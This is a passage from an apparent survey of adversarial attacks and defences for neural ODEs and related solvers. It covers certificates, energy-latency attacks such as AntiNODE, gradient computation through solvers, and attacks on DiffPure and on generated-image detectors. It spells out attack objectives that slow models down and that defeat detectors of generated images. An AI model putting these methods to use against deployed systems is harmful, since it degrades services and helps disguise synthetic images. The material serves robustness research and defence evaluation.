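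An attack can change the sequence of steps the solver takes, which an analysis of the equation alone would miss. In another test, on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, an attack that tried only to change these steps succeeded on 98.9% of images with ordinary training, 99.3% with adversarial training, and 73.4% with GAINS.

These certificates cover small greyscale images and a network with two convolutional layers and one ODE layer. Obtaining them also reduces clean accuracy, by 3.3 percentage points on MNIST and 13.5 on Fashion-MNIST at the smaller training budget.

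### FI-ODE: a set that solutions never leave

In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) prove that a set of states is forward invariant, meaning that a solution that starts inside it never leaves. They prove this from the equation instead of following every step of the solver. For a classifier, a useful set would be one where the correct class has the highest score.

A solution can leave the set only by crossing the set's edge, so it is enough to check the edge. Suppose the set consists of all states where some function V is at most c. If V is decreasing along solutions wherever it equals c, no solution that starts in the set can leave it. If V decreases fast enough there, this remains true when a perturbation changes the equation slightly.

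The edge contains infinitely many points, so a program checks a sample of them and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the rate at which V falls at the rest. Suppose V falls at a rate of at least 0.3 at every sampled point, each point on the edge is within 0.01 of a sample, and the rate changes by at most 20 per unit of distance (the Lipschitz constant). The rate at any point on the edge then differs from the rate at the nearest sample by at most 0.2, so V falls at a rate of at least 0.1 everywhere on the edge. The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

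FI-ODE's main application is control, such as keeping a machine within safe limits. The researchers believe they were the first to train neural ODE controllers with useful guarantees of this kind, and they also used the method to certify image classifiers. Unlike SODEF's guarantee, forward invariance applies at every moment, so it doesn't depend on running the equation for long enough. But it is a property of the exact solution, and a solver with a loose tolerance could cross a boundary that the exact solution would never cross.

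## From 2021: attacks that exploit the ODE solver

All the attacks on neural ODEs described so far try to change the model's answer. An attacker can also try to delay the answer by making the numerical solver that computes it take longer. The solver also makes ordinary attacks harder, because they need a gradient and some of the methods for computing it are inaccurate.

### Making the solver take more steps

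Researchers had already attacked the running time of other models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to waste energy or time, and in one test made Microsoft's online translator take 6,000 times as long to respond. *ILFO* (2020) targeted image classifiers that skip layers to save energy, and forced them to run more layers. In their 2025 survey, *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues note that such networks often have a fixed worst case. A classifier can't run more layers than it has, but the architecture of a neural ODE doesn't limit how many steps an adaptive solver takes.

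An attacker may need to change the input only very slightly. In the earlier example of the crude solver, moving x from 0.159 to 0.161 increased the number of steps from one to two. The solver then computed f five times instead of twice, so a change of about 1% in the input more than doubled the work.

An attacker can't follow the gradient of the number of steps, because it is a whole number and changes only in jumps. But the step lengths vary smoothly with the input, and because the steps always have to cover the same interval, shorter steps mean more of them. Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AntiNODE*, therefore search for a perturbed image x′ that solves

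minimise H_avg(x′) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖

H_avg = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · e^(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Hⱼ)

Here N is the number of steps, Hᵢ is the length of step i, and the weight wᵢ is proportional to Hᵢ. The constant λ sets the penalty on distortion. The attack keeps pixels in their legal range with Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution. If wᵢ equals Hᵢ, two steps of 0.5 give an H_avg of 0.25, and four steps of 0.25 give 0.0625. The exponentials give the longest steps slightly more weight.

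This objective has no term that keeps the label correct. Some other energy attacks include one, so that the victim sees a slow but correct answer.

The same group had introduced the idea in 2021 as NODEAttack, which it tested on two datasets and two solvers, reporting that the perturbed inputs used up to 168% more energy than the average clean test input. Haque and colleagues tested AntiNODE on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three solvers and report that its inputs "can decrease up to 335% efficiency". Efficiency can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must mean that some measure of resource use rose by 335%, to 4.35 times its normal value. This is the maximum over the settings tested, so the typical increase is smaller.

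Haque and colleagues also found that the perturbed inputs transfer between solvers and between architectures. Transfer between solvers is unsurprising, because every adaptive solver shortens its steps where the solution changes sharply, and the learned equation determines where that happens. How much a solver shortens its steps depends on its order. The fifth-order Dormand–Prince solver halves its step only when the error estimate grows about 32-fold, whereas a solver whose error grows with the square of the step length halves its step when the estimate grows fourfold.

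### Capping the number of evaluations

The obvious defence is to limit how many times the solver may compute f. But if the solver gives up at the limit, the attacker can prevent an answer instead of just delaying it. A better design would finish the calculation with longer steps and accept a larger error.

The closest evidence on how much accuracy this loses comes from 2021 work by Carrara and colleagues. When they loosened the tolerance of trained networks from 0.001 to 1, the error on clean images rose from 0.5% to 1.2% on MNIST and from 9.2% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10. That is a small loss in return for a bound on running time, and a fallback would affect only images that reach the limit. But these are averages over ordinary images, which are easy for the solver. Long steps are least accurate for the images that reach the limit, so their error rate could be much higher.

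The solver that Zeqiri and colleagues built for their certificates has a minimum step length, which limits the number of accepted steps. If the minimum is 0.01 and the interval has length 1, the solver can take at most about 100 accepted steps. Their method also lists every sequence of steps that the solver could take within a perturbation budget. In principle, the longest sequence would be a certificate of running time for that image. Their attack on the solver's steps is weaker evidence about latency because it tried only to change the sequence, which doesn't necessarily make it longer.

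### Four ways to differentiate through a solver

Attacks that aim to change the predicted label still need the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Computing it by backpropagating through the solver's steps requires storing every intermediate state, while the adjoint method's memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

The adjoint method is vulnerable to error because it has to retrace the path of the state. For example, the equation dz/dt = −10z shrinks a starting value of 1 to about 0.000045 by time 1. Solved backwards, the same equation multiplies any error by about 22,000. If the computed end state is off by only 0.00001, the solver arrives back at 1.22 or 0.78 instead of 1. The gradient would still be correct in this linear example, because the derivative of f is −10 everywhere. In a trained network the derivative depends on the state, so the solver evaluates it at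 the wrong states and the gradient can be wrong.

This method is therefore least reliable for neural ODEs designed to be stable, because an equation that pulls solutions together forwards in time pushes them apart backwards in time. *Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Modelling in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) describes the gradients of the original adjoint method as incorrect and notes that one proposed correction works only with fixed steps. It also reports that attacks easily fool networks trained with the corrected method.

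A compromise is to store only some of the states, called checkpoints, and recompute the ones in between during the backward pass. With 100 steps, an attacker can store every tenth state and then recompute ten at a time, holding about 20 states instead of 100. This gives the same gradient as full storage but requires roughly one extra forward pass.

*Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* (2022) takes a fourth route. It follows a matrix ξ(t) that records how the state at time t depends on each entry of the starting state:

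dξ/dt = (∂f/∂x) · ξ, with ξ(0) equal to the identity matrix

One forward solve then gives the derivatives of every output without retracing the path. This helps an attacker who will accept any wrong class. In tests on MNIST digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, an attack that could change its target as it ran succeeded about as often as nine separate targeted attacks on each digit, and was about nine times faster. But the matrix has n² entries for a state with n entries, which means 38,416 for a 196-pixel digit and over 9 million for a CIFAR-10 image.

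| Method | Memory for N steps | Main weakness for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through every step | N states | Runs out of memory |
| Backpropagation with checkpoints | About 2√N states | One extra forward pass |
| Adjoint equation | Independent of N | The retraced path can drift |
| Sensitivity equation | An n × n matrix | Too large for most images |

An attack can succeed with an inexact gradient. The score-based attacks of 2018 did so with estimates almost perpendicular to the true gradient, because their errors were random and cancelled over hundreds of steps. The adjoint method's errors are more harmful to an attack because they can point the same way at every step. An adversarial example found with a poor gradient is still real, but when an attack that uses one fails, the gradient may be the cause.

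### Attacking at one tolerance, defending at another

Carrara and colleagues proposed using the solver's tolerance as a defence. They first ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with the attacker and defender using the same tolerance. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image at every tolerance from 0.0001 to 1, although the average perturbation grew about sixfold. On MNIST, its success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.7%.

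They then kept the attacker's tolerance at 0.001, the value used in training, and drew the defender's at random between 0.00001 and 0.1. The perturbed images were most effective when the two tolerances matched. At the loosest settings, the network correctly classified about 60% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images and about 90% of the clean ones.

Their detector classifies each image 20 times at random tolerances and rejects it unless enough of the answers agree. When they required all 20 to agree, the detector kept 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and let through 15% of the adversarial ones. Classifying an image this way takes about 20 times as much computation.

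The attack in these tests was mild. It used five rounds of binary search with at most 100 optimisation steps each, whereas Carlini and Wagner's own comparison used 20 rounds of 10,000. It also looks for the smallest perturbation that works, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where almost any change to the network can restore the correct label. In the cat example, the smallest perturbation brings the score just below zero, so a different tolerance that raised the score by 0.01 would undo it. The full sign perturbation brings the score to −0.06 and would survive that change. Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations had transferred poorly for the same reason.

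Most importantly, the attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence. One who did would treat the tolerance τ as another random transformation and average over it:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · average over τ of f_τ(x + δ)

Here f_τ is Carlini and Wagner's misclassification term, computed with the solver at tolerance τ. A positive κ would push the image further past the decision boundary. The attack uses expectation over transformation, which had already broken the random resizing defence in 2018. Carrara and colleagues suspected that an attacker would need a large budget to cover a wide range of tolerances, and left the adaptive attack to later work. Until someone runs it, the detector's figures measure only how well perturbations transfer from one tolerance to others.

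### Purification by diffusion

Inaccurate gradients have mattered most for DiffPure, a defence that Weili Nie and colleagues proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure cleans a picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier, not a neural ODE. It adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise by solving a stochastic differential equation, which includes a random term.

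For CIFAR-10, the added noise has a standard deviation about five times the usual budget of 8/255. The noise alone wouldn't protect the linear cat classifier, because it points in a random direction and typically shifts the score by about 0.09, too little to cancel the aligned perturbation's shift of 0.96. The protection has to come from the diffusion model, which is supposed to remove the perturbation as it turns the noisy picture into a natural one.

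A white-box attacker has to differentiate through the whole cleaning process, which runs a large network about a hundred times. Storing all the intermediate results took too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method and ran AutoAttack with the resulting gradients. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a wide residual network, higher than that of the adversarially trained networks of the time.

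Later attacks lowered that figure. *DiffAttack* (2023), by Mintong Kang and colleagues, split the cleaning process into segments to save memory and added a loss that pushes the intermediate pictures away from those the process would normally produce. It lowered the robust accuracy of purification defences on CIFAR-10 by over 20%. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim backpropagated directly through a version of the process with fewer steps, using PGD with gradients averaged over many random draws. Robust accuracy for the same type of network fell to 46.84%.

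This drop of 24 percentage points cannot all be attributed to the adjoint method, because Lee and Kim also replaced AutoAttack, which is poorly suited to randomised defences. The lower figure is still more credible, because each additional failure is an actual image that fooled the defence.

In a 2024 paper later retitled *DiffBreak*, Andre Kassis and colleagues found flaws in the gradient code that earlier evaluations had used, and wrote a library that differentiates through the cleaning process reliably. With correct gradients, standard attacks drastically reduced the defence's robustness. They argue that such an attack in effect targets the diffusion model, steering it towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so purification can't be assumed to return a picture to the set of natural ones.

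They also objected to testing each adversarial image only once. The cleaning is random, so an attacker whose image fails can submit it again. An image that fools the defence 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A defender can clean several copies and take a majority vote, which preserved some robustness against norm-bounded perturbations. Kassis and colleagues defeated the vote as well, but with perturbations that only had to be hard to see, so that result isn't comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255.

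### Detectors of generated images

Diffusion models can also detect pictures that other diffusion models have made. A detector called DIRE solves a differential equation to turn a picture into noise, solves it in reverse to rebuild the picture, and measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. This difference is usually smaller for generated pictures than for real ones.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked DIRE by treating the whole process as a neural ODE and computing the gradient with the adjoint method. They also attacked two related detectors, LaRE² and AEROBLADE. For each of four image generators, they collected 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images and trained every detector on matching data. 100 steps of Auto-PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all twelve trained detectors to nearly 0%.

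The adjoint gradients were evidently good enough here, but the differential equation isn't what makes these detectors fragile. LaRE² adds noise in a single step and AEROBLADE doesn't use the diffusion process at all, so ordinary backpropagation works on both, and they failed just as completely. According to Jiang and colleagues, all three detectors are fragile because the differences they measure are very faint compared with the perturbation.

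The perturbations also transferred. When the attacker knew neither the target's method nor its training data, average accuracy was between 49.3% and 52.0%, about the same as guessing. For AEROBLADE it was 50.00% for every combination of training data. Since half the pictures were real and half were generated, this strongly suggests the detector gave every picture the same label. A transferred attack can therefore make such a detector useless without letting the attacker choose the label for each picture. Adversarial training and diffusion purification gave only limited protection.

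### When the correct answer moves with the input

In scientific computing, the solver can be used to check the model's output instead of being part of the model. A neural operator is a network trained to imitate a slow numerical solver, for example by predicting how a fluid will flow from its starting state. If an attacker changes the starting state, the true flow changes too, so a large change in the network's output isn't necessarily a mistake.

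Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, compares three quantities that an attack could maximise, where F is the network and G the solver:

- ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, the change in the network's output
- ‖F(x + δ) − G(x)‖, the distance from the original correct answer
- ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖, the distance from the correct answer for the perturbed input

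Suppose a network with inputs u and v has learned 10u + v, but the true answer is 10u. With an L2 budget of 0.1, an attack on the first quantity mostly changes u. The network's output moves by about 1, but the true answer moves almost as far, so the error grows by only 0.01. An attack on the third quantity changes only v, and the error grows by 0.1.

The attacker needs the derivatives of both the solver and the network to follow the gradient of the third quantity. Running the solver again on each perturbed input gives the new correct answer but not how that answer changes with the input, which takes an adjoint calculation or something equivalent. On one example from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, this attack raised the error from 34.82 to 263.9. Sun also trained networks on the inputs that such attacks found, and reports that they became more robust and more accurate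 on ordinary inputs. In image classifiers, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. One likely reason is that a classifier has to learn the same label for all perturbed versions of an input, whereas the solver gives each version its own correct answer.
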